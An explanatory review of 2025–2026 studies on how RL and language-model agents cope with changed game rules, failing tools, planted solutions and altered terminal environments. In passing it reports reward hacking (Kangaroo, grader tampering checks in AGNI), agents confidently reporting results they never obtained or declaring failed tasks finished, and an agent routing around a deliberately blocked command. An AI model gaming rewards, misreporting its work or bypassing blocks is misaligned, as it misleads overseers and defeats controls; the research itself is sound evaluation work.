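Some agents scored higher in the altered games. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 and DQN's from 59,000 to 235,000, but PPO's fell from 29,000 to 4,000. In a version of Asterix with a different main character, C51's score rose more than tenfold. Random play also scored almost ten times as much as in the original, so points must have been easier to score in the altered game.

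For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues used data from 128 people, each of whom played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. The average score rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

These results show that most of the variations don't make the game harder for a beginner. The results are less useful for comparing how well people and agents adapt, partly because people could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game and the agents could not. Everyone also played the variation last, so practice could have raised their scores. A control group that kept playing the original would have shown by how much. At least some people also knew what had changed, since a sample instruction page for Freeway states that all the cars have stopped.

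The way Blüml and colleagues measure change also makes the contrast look larger. They subtract the score of random play from each score, then divide the change by the original result:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}}-R_{\text{altered}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}$$

In Pong, people scored about 3 points higher against the lazy opponent, which counts as a 55% improvement because they had been only 5 points better than random play. IMPALA lost 3 points, which counts as a 10% drop. Although people improved and PPO's score fell sharply, they scored similarly in the altered game, with −12 for people and −15 for PPO.

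### Other reasons for a drop

Testing an agent on an easier version of a game rules out only one alternative to the shortcut explanation, and only if that version is easier for the agent as well as for people. Distinguishing the other explanations from a shortcut requires additional controls, some of which the two HackAtari studies included.

| Other explanation | Control | Use in the HackAtari studies |
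|---|---|---|
| The screen looks unfamiliar | Give the agent objects instead of raw pixels | Several object-centric agents in 2025 |
| The agent memorised a routine or layout | Vary starting states and layouts | Slightly varied starts; original layouts in training |
| The altered game is harder | Have people play it, or train new agents on it | People in both studies; new agents for nine variations in 2024 |
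| Several things changed at once | Alter one feature at a time | Some variations |

Repainting an object changes a neural network's input but shouldn't affect how anyone plays. In variations of Breakout that changed only colours, PPO's score dropped from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, while turning all the blocks red did no harm.

The agent may have failed to recognise the ball in its new colour, like an agent that doesn't recognise a grey key, so the result doesn't show that it had learned a rule such as "hit the white thing". PPO converts the screen to shades of grey, so a new colour also changes how bright the ball looks against the background.

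Giving agents information about objects instead of raw pixels helps here. The comparison below uses PPO with binary masks, which show where objects are but not their colour.

| Change | PPO with pixels | PPO with binary masks |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |
| Boxing: player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| River Raid: colours change | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
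| Boxing: boxers swap positions | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 |

The masks almost eliminated the performance drops caused by colour, so those drops came from how the agents processed the image and not from a poor strategy. But when the boxers swapped positions, the masks made performance much worse. Perhaps the agent could no longer identify its own boxer by colour and relied on position instead.

An agent might have memorised a sequence of moves from a fixed starting state. Blüml and colleagues partly controlled for this in both the original and altered games by starting each episode after a random number of idle steps, up to 30, and by having the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. An agent that depended on an exact sequence should therefore have failed in the original game too.

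An agent can still memorise a layout. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields by one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them by three pixels cut it to 475. A shift this small can hardly make the game harder, and people did slightly better with the three-pixel shift. PPO's score was unaffected by the one-pixel shift and fell by less than a fifth with the three-pixel shift. DQN's play seems to have depended heavily on the shields' exact positions.

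Similarly, in Ms. Pac-Man, the PPO agent trained in the old maze lost most of its score in a new one, but an agent trained in the new maze did almost as well there as the first had in the old. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that such agents memorize a path instead of learning to navigate. This is a serious limitation, but it differs from following the opponent in Pong because the memorized path did lead to the dots in the old maze, while the opponent's paddle never determined where the ball would go.

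Langosco and colleagues' distinction between goal misgeneralisation and capability failure would be useful for these cases. Both produce a low score, so a tester has to watch what the agent does to tell them apart. Testers could also train agents on slightly varied layouts to see whether a little variety helps as much as it did in CoinRun.

**Variations that are harder than intended.** The Bank Heist variation is a poor example of an easier game. The player robs banks while avoiding the police, and the variation replaces two banks with police cars. Every pixel-based agent tested on it scored zero. People did only slightly worse than before, partly because robbing a bank now earned more points.

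A change that makes a game trivial for people can still hurt an agent with a sensible strategy. One Freeway variation stops all the cars, which doubled people's scores from 18 to 36, while PPO's fell from 31 to 8. An agent that has learned to wait for a car to pass might wait forever behind a stationary one. Waiting was the right response to traffic in the original game, so it isn't a shortcut. The agent has failed to adapt to a mechanism change.

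Small details of the change also affect the results. HackAtari has another version with stopped cars, apparently at the edge of the road, in which PPO's score rose to 39. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, with its score rising from 33 to 35 in the first version and falling to 11 in the second. Testing only one version would have led to the wrong conclusion about one of the agents.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. When the 2025 study removed the monkeys and coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while people's rose from 460 to 2,431. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as rescuing the joey. PPO had learned what the game actually rewards, and the variation removed that reward, so the drop in score doesn't show that PPO had learned a correlate of its reward instead of the cause.

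The original score was therefore a poor measure of the intended task, and the agent's behaviour is closer to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. The remedy also differs from the one for Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues gave their SCoBots an extra reward based on the kangaroo's distance from the joey, and these agents completed the level.

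## Language-model agents facing unannounced changes in rules and tools

In a language-model agent, a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a command or a call to an outside tool, and reads the result before choosing the next. The model's input normally includes the session's history, so the agent can in principle change its approach after one surprising result, whereas the PPO agents in the grid worlds needed more than 100,000 further training steps.

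Three tests from 2026 examine whether language-model agents change course. In the first, a rule the agent has confirmed stops holding. In the second, the tools it relies on start to fail and similar ones start to work. In the third, nothing goes wrong, but the environment contains something that would make the task much easier.

### A machine whose rule changes

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, adapted an experiment that psychologists use to study how children learn about causes. A machine lights up when certain objects, known as blickets, are on it. The agent has five objects, A to E. With each action it places or removes one object and sees whether the machine is lit. At the end it must say which objects are blickets, and whether it takes all of them or any one of them to light the machine. The agent has 75 actions. Testing all 32 combinations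 takes 31, which leaves enough to start again after a change.

In the "hidden moderator" condition, the machine at first needs A and B together to light up. After it has lit up three times, the rule changes without notice. In the hard version, the machine then needs C, D and E together, a mechanism change.

Alderete and colleagues compared three agents, all using Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

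- The **base agent** gets only a description of the task.
- The **structured agent** also gets a written procedure with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify the answer.
- The **monitored agent** gets the procedure and a set of monitors. In one of them, a smaller model reads the recent steps and scores whether a rule that used to work has stopped working. If the score is high enough, the agent receives a message that the rule appears to have changed, and the procedure gains a stage for investigating it.

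Each agent played 50 episodes of the hard version.

| Agent | Answered before the change | Gave the old rule after the change | Lit the machine under the new rule | Correct among these | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13 | 7 | 30 | 22 (73%) | 70% |
| Structured | 3 | 14 | 33 | 31 (94%) | 68% |
| Monitored | 4 | 3 | 43 | 41 (95%) | 90% |

The procedure helped agents learn the new rule. In all eight of its errors under that rule, the base agent named all five objects, so it had rejected the old answer, A and B, but hadn't narrowed the set down. With the monitor, the agent submitted the old rule in 3 episodes instead of 14, but accuracy barely changed once an agent had lit the machine under the new rule. The overall scores of 70% and 68% don't show the procedure's benefit because the structured agent triggered the change more often and then frequently submitted the old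 rule.

Those 14 episodes may not all have been failures to notice. Alderete and colleagues describe them as cases where the agent answered before seeing any evidence of the change, but they sort episodes by how often the machine lit up, and the evidence against the old rule appears when the machine stays dark. An agent that tried A and B again, saw nothing happen and submitted them anyway would fall into the same group. The monitor's success suggests that some agents did this, since the monitor is meant to react when a rule stops working, but it may have helped only by keeping agents experimenting for longer.

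The agent's own experiments trigger the change, so an agent that answers early can avoid it. In an easier version, where a single object worked after the change, Alderete and colleagues also tried changing the rule after five activations instead of three. The base agent answered before the change in 47 of 50 episodes and scored 100%. The monitored agent experimented more, met the change more often and scored 84%. Testers could measure adaptation better by changing the rule at a fixed step and requiring the agent to continue past it.

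The monitored agent's designers also wrote the monitor knowing that a rule change was coming, an advantage that SAIL-ON's separation of teams would have ruled out. The monitor's message to the agent partly discloses the novelty. The result is good evidence that a second model can recognise this kind of change from the agent's record and that telling the agent helps, but it is weaker evidence about changes that nobody has written a monitor for.

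In another condition, the right pair lit the machine only 70% of the time, and monitoring didn't help. All three agents gave the correct answer in 73 to 77% of episodes, although a monitor for random results fired in 77% of them. An agent that knows results are noisy still has to work out how many times to repeat a test. The right pair would fail three times in a row with a probability of $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$, so three failures are fairly good grounds for rejecting a pair, while one is not.

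### Interchangeable tools

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) borrows from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In that test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out the rule after being told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. Psychologists call it perseveration when someone keeps sorting by the old rule.

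Ye replaces the cards with tools. The agent handles 90 requests to schedule meetings and has three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All 15 tools take the same inputs, and their names and descriptions don't show which will work. At any moment, the tools in one group always work and those in the other two always fail, returning only a failure notice. Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25.

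Ye then continues three copies of the session. B keeps working in the first, A works again in the second, and C works for the first time in the third. Because the copies share one history, they are much more closely matched than NovPhy's tasks. Ye later branches the sessions again and finds that the latest change matters much more than the depth of the branch or the route to it.

The main score, set-shifting accuracy, multiplies the shares of calls that go to the working group. If $s_k$ is that share after the $k$-th change, then

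$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k.$$

An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes gets a $\Phi$ of 0.25, even if it completes every request. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often called several groups, and sent only 52% of its calls to B even when B kept working. Its share was also 52% when A came back. Its low $\Phi$ is therefore a poor measure of how it responds to change.

Completion is easier to interpret. A request counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool and the required supporting tools, and does nothing forbidden, such as sending an email when the user asked for a draft. The following figures are averages over 16 runs and cover the 25 requests after the sessions split.

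| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time | Adaptation gap for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 11 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 28 points |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 40 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 41 points |

Every model had the most trouble with the group that had never worked before. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye ran only six times, completed 99% of requests after the change to C. Like GPT-5.5, it kept calling the other groups alongside C. The extra calls protect against undetected failures but take more time, so whether making them is a fault depends on what they cost.

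Failing to reach C counts as perseveration only if the agent had first settled on B. Ye counts an agent as settled if at least 80% of its calls went to B in the five requests before the change. DeepSeek met this standard in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When they missed C in these runs, they almost always called B instead. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its failures have another cause.

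In one logged run, a DeepSeek agent chose group A at the start and kept using it after the changes to B and then C. At the second change, it noted that all the tools had failed, took a meeting time from a time-zone tool, drafted the email and finished. A MiMo agent reacted to the change by making eight slot-finding calls instead of its usual three, but all eight went to groups A and B.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that language-model agents explore by varying what they sample, not by updating a model of their environment. The MiMo run fits this description, and so does an experiment in the July version of *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*. When Ye instructed DeepSeek to vary its choice of tools, it used about twice as many different tools as when it was told to follow the latest feedback, but it didn't consistently make more correct calls.

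The instruction to follow feedback was much more effective. It told the agent to keep using whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups as soon as one failed. GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, and both stopped missing group C. MiMo and Gemini barely improved. So the two stronger models could switch but did not do so reliably by default. But the instruction nearly tells agents the answer to the test. It also tells them not to mix groups, which raises $\Phi$ even for an agent that was already completing its requests.

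Ye also tested whether the bare failure notices caused the rigidity, by replacing them with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. Accuracy hardly changed for GPT-5.5 (five runs) or DeepSeek (four runs). Ye concludes that sparse feedback alone doesn't explain the rigidity. That may be right, but "temporarily" gives an agent a reason to try the tool again, so a message that the service had closed would have been a better test.

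Part of the apparent hedging is a sensible reading of the tool descriptions. In a cloud-storage version with five groups, GPT-5.5 called all five per request when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but 1.15 on average when the descriptions presented them as rival providers.

### A solution in the working directory

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions into the environments of three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, which has varied command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which has real bugs from software projects, they placed a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and calendars, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

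This is a shortcut novelty, like the chest in NovelGym, so success rates alone would not show whether agents had overlooked it. Engländer and colleagues therefore counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's input and how often the agent did anything with it, even just opening the file. They ran each task ten times.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: found / used | SWE-Bench: found / used | AppWorld: found / used |
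|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, further trained on terminal tasks | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

Engländer and colleagues say that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs, even in the best set-up. This holds by a wide margin for all three models on two of the three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, it holds only for gpt-oss-120b, while the other two models used the solution in about 63% of the runs in which they found it.

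Differences in the instructions explain part of the gap between benchmarks. The Terminal-Bench instructions told agents to investigate every file they discovered, so agents that ignored the solution file were also disobeying an instruction. With a plainer prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 23% of runs instead of 37%. The AppWorld instructions required agents to open the list of commands but didn't tell them to investigate what they found, so the high discovery rates there are unsurprising.

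An agent might have good reasons to leave such a file alone, since it could be a trap or using it could look like cheating. To check, Engländer and colleagues took the runs in which agents saw the solution but didn't use it, and had GLM-4.7 classify the agents' written reasoning after they saw it. GLM-4.7 found no cases of suspicion, and found that the agent preferred its own approach in at most 5% of cases. On SWE-Bench, agents didn't mention the solution in their reasoning in at least 97% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention it in half of them, and mentioned it but moved on in another 45%. Written reasoning can leave out things that influenced a decision, so the agents may still have chosen not to use the solution, but these results make it more likely that they overlooked it.

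The agents could use the solutions when something drew their attention to them. Asking gpt-oss-120b, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised its use of the file on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%. Explicitly telling it to run the file raised use to 95%. Use also rose with more reasoning, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. More random sampling did not increase use, as *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* would suggest.

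Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them more successful on SWE-Bench but less likely to use a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with the editor go straight to editing instead of looking around. A benchmark score would reflect only the improvement. Success rates can also change little when a solution command is available, as on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b's rate rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%.

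Engländer and colleagues tested none of the leading proprietary models, so the rates may not apply to them. The experiment shows that agents overlook unexpected help, but because the solutions were present from the start of each task, it doesn't show how agents respond when help appears halfway through. Noticing help is also only the first step towards revising a strategy.

### How many failures justify switching

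The three tests provide evidence of very different strength. When A and B stop lighting a machine they have always lit, the result contradicts the rule, and an agent that assumes the machine is reliable should give up the rule at once. A tool's first failure is more ambiguous, because tools also fail for temporary reasons such as a busy server. The planted solution contradicts nothing, so a monitor that detects only failures would miss it.

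Ye's tools either always work or always fail, and Ye leaves tools that work only some of the time to future research. Those are the tools for which persistence is hardest to judge. Suppose a tool normally succeeds on 90% of calls, and the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that its reliability has dropped to 50%. A failure is five times as likely from the degraded tool (0.5 against 0.1), while a success is only five ninths as likely (0.5 against 0.9). If the calls are independent, then after $f$ failures and $s$ successes the odds that the tool has degraded are

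$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 5^f \times \left(\frac{5}{9}\right)^s.$$

| Results | Probability that the tool has degraded |
|---|---|
| 1 failure | 9% |
| 2 failures in a row | 34% |
| 3 failures in a row | 72% |
| 4 failures and 4 successes | 55% |

Three failures in a row would be convincing evidence that a tool has degraded, but a tool that works half the time fails all three calls only one time in eight. More typically, its failures and successes are evenly mixed, and it takes about eight calls before degradation becomes the likelier explanation. An agent that keeps calling the tool during those eight calls is not being rigid. An agent that followed Ye's instruction to switch at the first failure would abandon a healthy tool after ten calls on average.

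When an agent should switch also depends on how reliable the alternative is. If the probability of degradation is $q$, the next call to the old tool succeeds with probability $0.9 - 0.4q$. A tool that works 80% of the time is therefore better once $q$ exceeds 25%, which happens after two failures in a row. If the alternative works only 70% of the time, $q$ has to exceed 50%, which takes three failures in a row. If the alternative is as reliable as the old tool was before any degradation, and trying it has no downside, it is worth using after a single failure.

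None of this justifies staying with group A, as the DeepSeek agent did. If a working tool fails one time in ten and a broken one always fails, each failure makes the odds that the tool is broken ten times higher. Starting from the same 2%, three failures bring the probability to 95%. The agent did not respond to the first change, and it kept its routine for all 25 requests after the second.

The calculation assumes that calls fail independently, but failures often cluster. During a brief outage, three retries within a second provide little more evidence than one, so waiting before a retry makes it more informative. Retrying a few times is also standard engineering practice. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plugin for Google's agent software that retries a failed tool up to three times, and a benchmark, ToolMaze, that separates temporary failures from permanent ones. But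 *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that models tend to abandon tasks after temporary tool errors instead of retrying or using another tool.

Counting only repeated calls to a failing tool would reward this kind of giving up. A fairer test would include both temporary and lasting failures, and compare when the agent switches with when the evidence justifies switching. The agent's final report also needs checking. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6 to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained.

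An action can succeed even though the agent receives an error, so retrying a booking, for example, could produce two. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking whether the action has already succeeded before trying again. The reverse also happens when a tool server changes what a tool does but keeps reporting success, and counting failures will not reveal the change.

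## Terminal tasks paired with a changed computer environment

A terminal agent is a language-model agent that types commands into a computer and reads the output. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) test such agents with a pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). AGNI identifies what a successful run relied on, breaks one of those things, and gives the agent the same task again. Some changes produce an error message, while others let a command finish normally but return the wrong result.

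The two tasks in a pair have the same instruction and success criterion, so they match more closely than NovPhy's pairs, whose layouts also differ. All seven models that Singh and colleagues tested did worse on the changed tasks. However, one of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also designed and built the changes and helped decide which to keep. That affects the size of the drop and the ranking of the models.

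### From a successful run to a changed task

A terminal task has three parts. The instruction $I$ states the goal, the environment $E$ is usually an isolated software container with its own files and programs, and the grader $G$ is a script that checks the outcome. AGNI replaces $E$ with a changed environment $E'$ and keeps $I$ and $G$.

An agent can usually reach the same result with many different commands, so a random change may not affect what it does. AGNI therefore chooses changes by working backwards from successful runs. GPT-5.5 does every step that needs a model.

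1. It attempts the unchanged task eight times. If every attempt fails, AGNI drops the task.
2. It reads these runs together with the task's reference solution, and lists what they took for granted that the instruction doesn't guarantee, such as a directory being writable.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions. They may concern what the agent finds on the computer, which commands it has, what it has permission to do, or how commands behave. GPT-5.5 writes five proposals for each of these four dimensions that suits the task.
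4. It rates how practical each proposal is and how far it would force a different approach. AGNI discards weak proposals and near-duplicates.
5. It builds the changed environment and writes an adapted reference solution. If either fails, it gets one chance to repair them.

AGNI keeps up to eight changed versions of each task. The prompts allow mechanical edits to the tests or the instruction, for example when a file has moved, so a changed version may not have exactly the same grader as the original. They forbid any edit that alters what counts as success or reveals the change.

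### What a pair has to pass

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The adapted reference solution passes in the changed environment | Tasks that have become impossible |
| The original reference solution fails there | Changes that leave the known solution intact |
| GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new attempts | Tasks that only someone who knew the change could solve |
| Every one of those successes shows adaptation to the change | Changes that an agent can avoid by luck or habit |
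| None of the eight attempts shows reward hacking | Tasks that invite an agent to fool the grader |

The first three checks depend on running code. For the last two, GPT-5.5 reads the transcripts. It also compares them with transcripts from the unchanged task to confirm that behaviour changed in the expected way.

Reward hacking here includes tampering with files that the grader reads or faking the result of a required operation. A single attempt disqualifies the pair, even if the run then fails the grader. The check can still miss a lot of cheating. If GPT-5.5 cheated 5% of the time on some task, there would be a 66% chance that it cheated in none of its eight runs. Another model might also cheat on tasks where GPT-5.5 did not, and that model's score would come from the grader alone. Because AGNI throws out the tasks on which it catches cheating, we can't use its results to estimate how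 often a changed environment leads agents to cheat.

### A blocked command and an unreadable log

In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register it with the server. In its successful runs, GPT-5.5 started the server with "nohup", a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI put a script of the same name, which does not launch the server, where the computer would find it first. The real command still exists elsewhere, and the agent can also start the server without using "nohup".

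Two runs of a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, hit the same error, "Operation not permitted". In one, the agent read the log, worked out that nohup was the obstacle, started the server without it, checked that the server responded, and passed all three tests. In the other, the agent kept trying launch commands that used nohup and failed all three. The grader counts getting past the refusal as success, though on a real machine somebody might have blocked the command on purpose.

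In another task, the agent must count the log lines that contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI stored the same logs in a different text encoding, UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters of these words. An ordinary search therefore returns a count of zero without an error message. In one GPT-5.4-mini run, the agent examined the raw bytes, decoded the text and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent also found the zeros suspicious, but it repeated the search and submitted the zeros.

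Both are mechanism changes, so a failed first command isn't evidence that the agent learned a shortcut. But the agent has up to 32 turns in a run, and it can find the evidence it needs to identify the cause on the computer. We can therefore learn more about an agent's ability to revise its approach from a failed run than from a single failed attempt at a changed lock.

AGNI also differs from the standard trial because the agent doesn't work in the unchanged environment first. The environment is new only relative to what the model learned in training. An agent that expects nohup to work is relying on how computers usually behave, since it hasn't seen nohup work during the session.

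Some pairs differ by more than one change. In the task "fix-git", the agent must recover lost edits to a website from the project's history in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. AGNI made Git resolve the conflict between two versions by reusing an old decision, which keeps the outdated text. Git reports that it has done this but also marks the file as ready to save. To set this up, AGNI also reconstructed the project's history, simplified the earlier versions and added a named pointer to the lost one. The pointer presumably makes the lost edits easier to find, so the changed task may be easier in one respect and harder in another.

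### Results for seven models

Singh and colleagues compare success rates on three versions of each task. The third version uses the changed environment, but the instruction discloses the novelty. From these rates they calculate the adaptation gap, the disclosure gain and the recovery fraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

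Suppose an agent completes 90% of the unchanged tasks, 60% of the changed ones and 80% of the changed ones with disclosure. Its adaptation gap is 30 points and its disclosure gain is 20 points, so disclosure recovers two thirds of the drop.

Of the task pairs, 140 come from Endless Terminals, a large collection of generated tasks; 118 from TB-Lite, a benchmark for developing terminal agents; and 87 from TB-2, the second version of Terminal-Bench. Each model attempted each version five times.

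| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
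| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| **Average gap** | **30.7 points** | **26.0 points** | **16.5 points** |

Success on the unchanged tasks does not reliably predict success on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 by about 2 points before the change and trailed it by about 13 afterwards. The ranking of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reversed.

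More reasoning before each action helped some models. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and its gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on the changed tasks at medium effort, and its gap was widest at high effort.

### Points lost and shares lost

The adaptation gap can't be larger than the success rate before the environment changes. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a small model, Qwen3-8B, at 1.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so its gap there could be at most 1.6 points, however badly it coped with change.

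The same limit distorts comparisons on TB-2. Which model seems to adapt better depends on the measure. Mistral-Large-3 lost fewer percentage points than GPT-5.4-mini (14.3 against 29.3) but a larger share of its original success rate (68% against 39%). The odds of success, $P/(1-P)$, fell by about the same factor for both models.

| Model on TB-2 | Points lost | Share of original success lost | Odds of success fell by a factor of |
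|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1 | 10% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.0 | 18% | 1.7 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 12.4 | 17% | 1.8 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 14.3 | 68% | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.7 | 53% | 2.5 |
| Grok-4.20 | 23.4 | 59% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.3 | 39% | 3.6 |

The drop in percentage points measures how many more tasks will fail after a change. The share of original successes lost is better for comparing how well agents adapt, because it estimates how often a change makes an agent fail tasks it could otherwise do. This share is unreliable when the original success rate is very low, because a few lucky runs can then shift it a lot.

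Comparing odds helps show whether a task has simply become harder. In a common statistical model of test difficulty, making a question harder by a fixed amount divides everyone's odds of answering it correctly by the same factor. The odds for Mistral-Large-3 and GPT-5.4-mini therefore fell about as much as we would expect if the changes added equal difficulty for both and neither was especially bad at adapting. This comparison is rough because the statistical model describes single questions, while these figures average over many tasks.

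The benchmark with the largest performance drop also depends on how the drop is measured. Endless Terminals has the largest average gap in points, but TB-Lite has the largest gap as a share of the original average, at 41% compared with 37% for Endless Terminals and 29% for TB-2. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the gap depends on a model's performance in the unchanged environment, and report that the changes in ranking persist when they divide the gap by that performance. On Endless Terminals, GPT-OSS-120B lost 63% of its original success rate and Grok-4.20 lost 51%.

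### Telling the agent what has changed

For the disclosed version, GPT-5.5 wrote a note of two to six sentences that describes the change without suggesting how to respond. Singh and colleagues report disclosure results only for Endless Terminals, where the note recovered an average of 71.7% of the adaptation gap, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models.

Disclosing the change recovered most of the gap, which is evidence that the added difficulty wasn't all in carrying out the new solution. Agents could do most of the lost tasks once they knew about the change. The remaining 28% or so of the gap is a rough estimate of the difficulty that persists even with that knowledge.

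It is only rough because a note can do more than fill in a missing fact. Telling an agent that the logs use UTF-16 almost gives it the solution. Any note about an unusual environment may also make an agent check its work more carefully. Testers could measure this second effect with a true note of the same length about something irrelevant to the task.

A high recovery fraction also does not mean that agents failed to notice the change. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs on Endless Terminals and mark the stages each one reached. An agent *recognises* a novelty when it treats the evidence as unexpected, *diagnoses* it when it identifies what changed well enough to respond, and *revises* its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a new method.

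| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the novelty | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.5 recognised novelties equally often, but Grok-4.20 frequently did not progress beyond recognising them. It repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one repeat, its next step was another repeat 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. In 31% of its runs, Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished immediately after a step that had failed or only partly worked.

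GPT-5.5 has two advantages in this comparison. It ran with high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning, and GPT-5.5 also judged its own transcripts. The lack of reasoning can't fully explain the results, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals.

Every model succeeded more often when it diagnosed the change before revising its strategy than when it revised without a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 96% of runs with a diagnosis and 68% of runs without one, and Grok-4.20 in 64% and 20%. This seems to conflict with SAIL-ON, where better diagnosis did not significantly improve adaptation. Perhaps diagnosis matters more on a computer, where the right fix often follows directly from the cause. But the changes that are easiest to diagnose may also be the easiest to fix, which would make diagnosis and success correlate even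 if diagnosis did not cause success.

### GPT-5.5 as builder, judge and contestant

SAIL-ON kept the people who wrote the novelties apart from the people who built the agents. AGNI gives GPT-5.5 both roles, which could bias its score in either direction.

AGNI keeps a changed task only if GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight attempts, which favours GPT-5.5. A task that it solves 25% of the time has a 90% chance of passing, compared with 34% for a task that it solves 5% of the time. AGNI therefore discards many of the changes that GPT-5.5 handles worst, but keeps changes that another model handles badly. The filter on unchanged tasks has a similar effect. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on the unchanged TB-2 tasks, compared with the 82.7% that Xie and colleagues list for it on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a whole, though differences in the software around the model may also have contributed to the gap.

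On the other hand, AGNI searches GPT-5.5's runs for assumptions, so the changes target that model's habits. Removing nohup wouldn't affect a model that never uses it. If this happened often, the other models' gaps would be too small compared with GPT-5.5's.

Singh and colleagues checked for this by measuring how often each model used the changed part of the environment. Across the three sets, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on changed tasks used it. At most 2.7% of a model's successful runs avoided it. This is good evidence that the changes are relevant to other models. It doesn't address the other bias, which comes from AGNI discarding tasks that GPT-5.5 couldn't solve. A model can also use the same component without relying on the same assumption about it. Having a model from another company build a second set of pairs would show whether the ranking depends on the builder.

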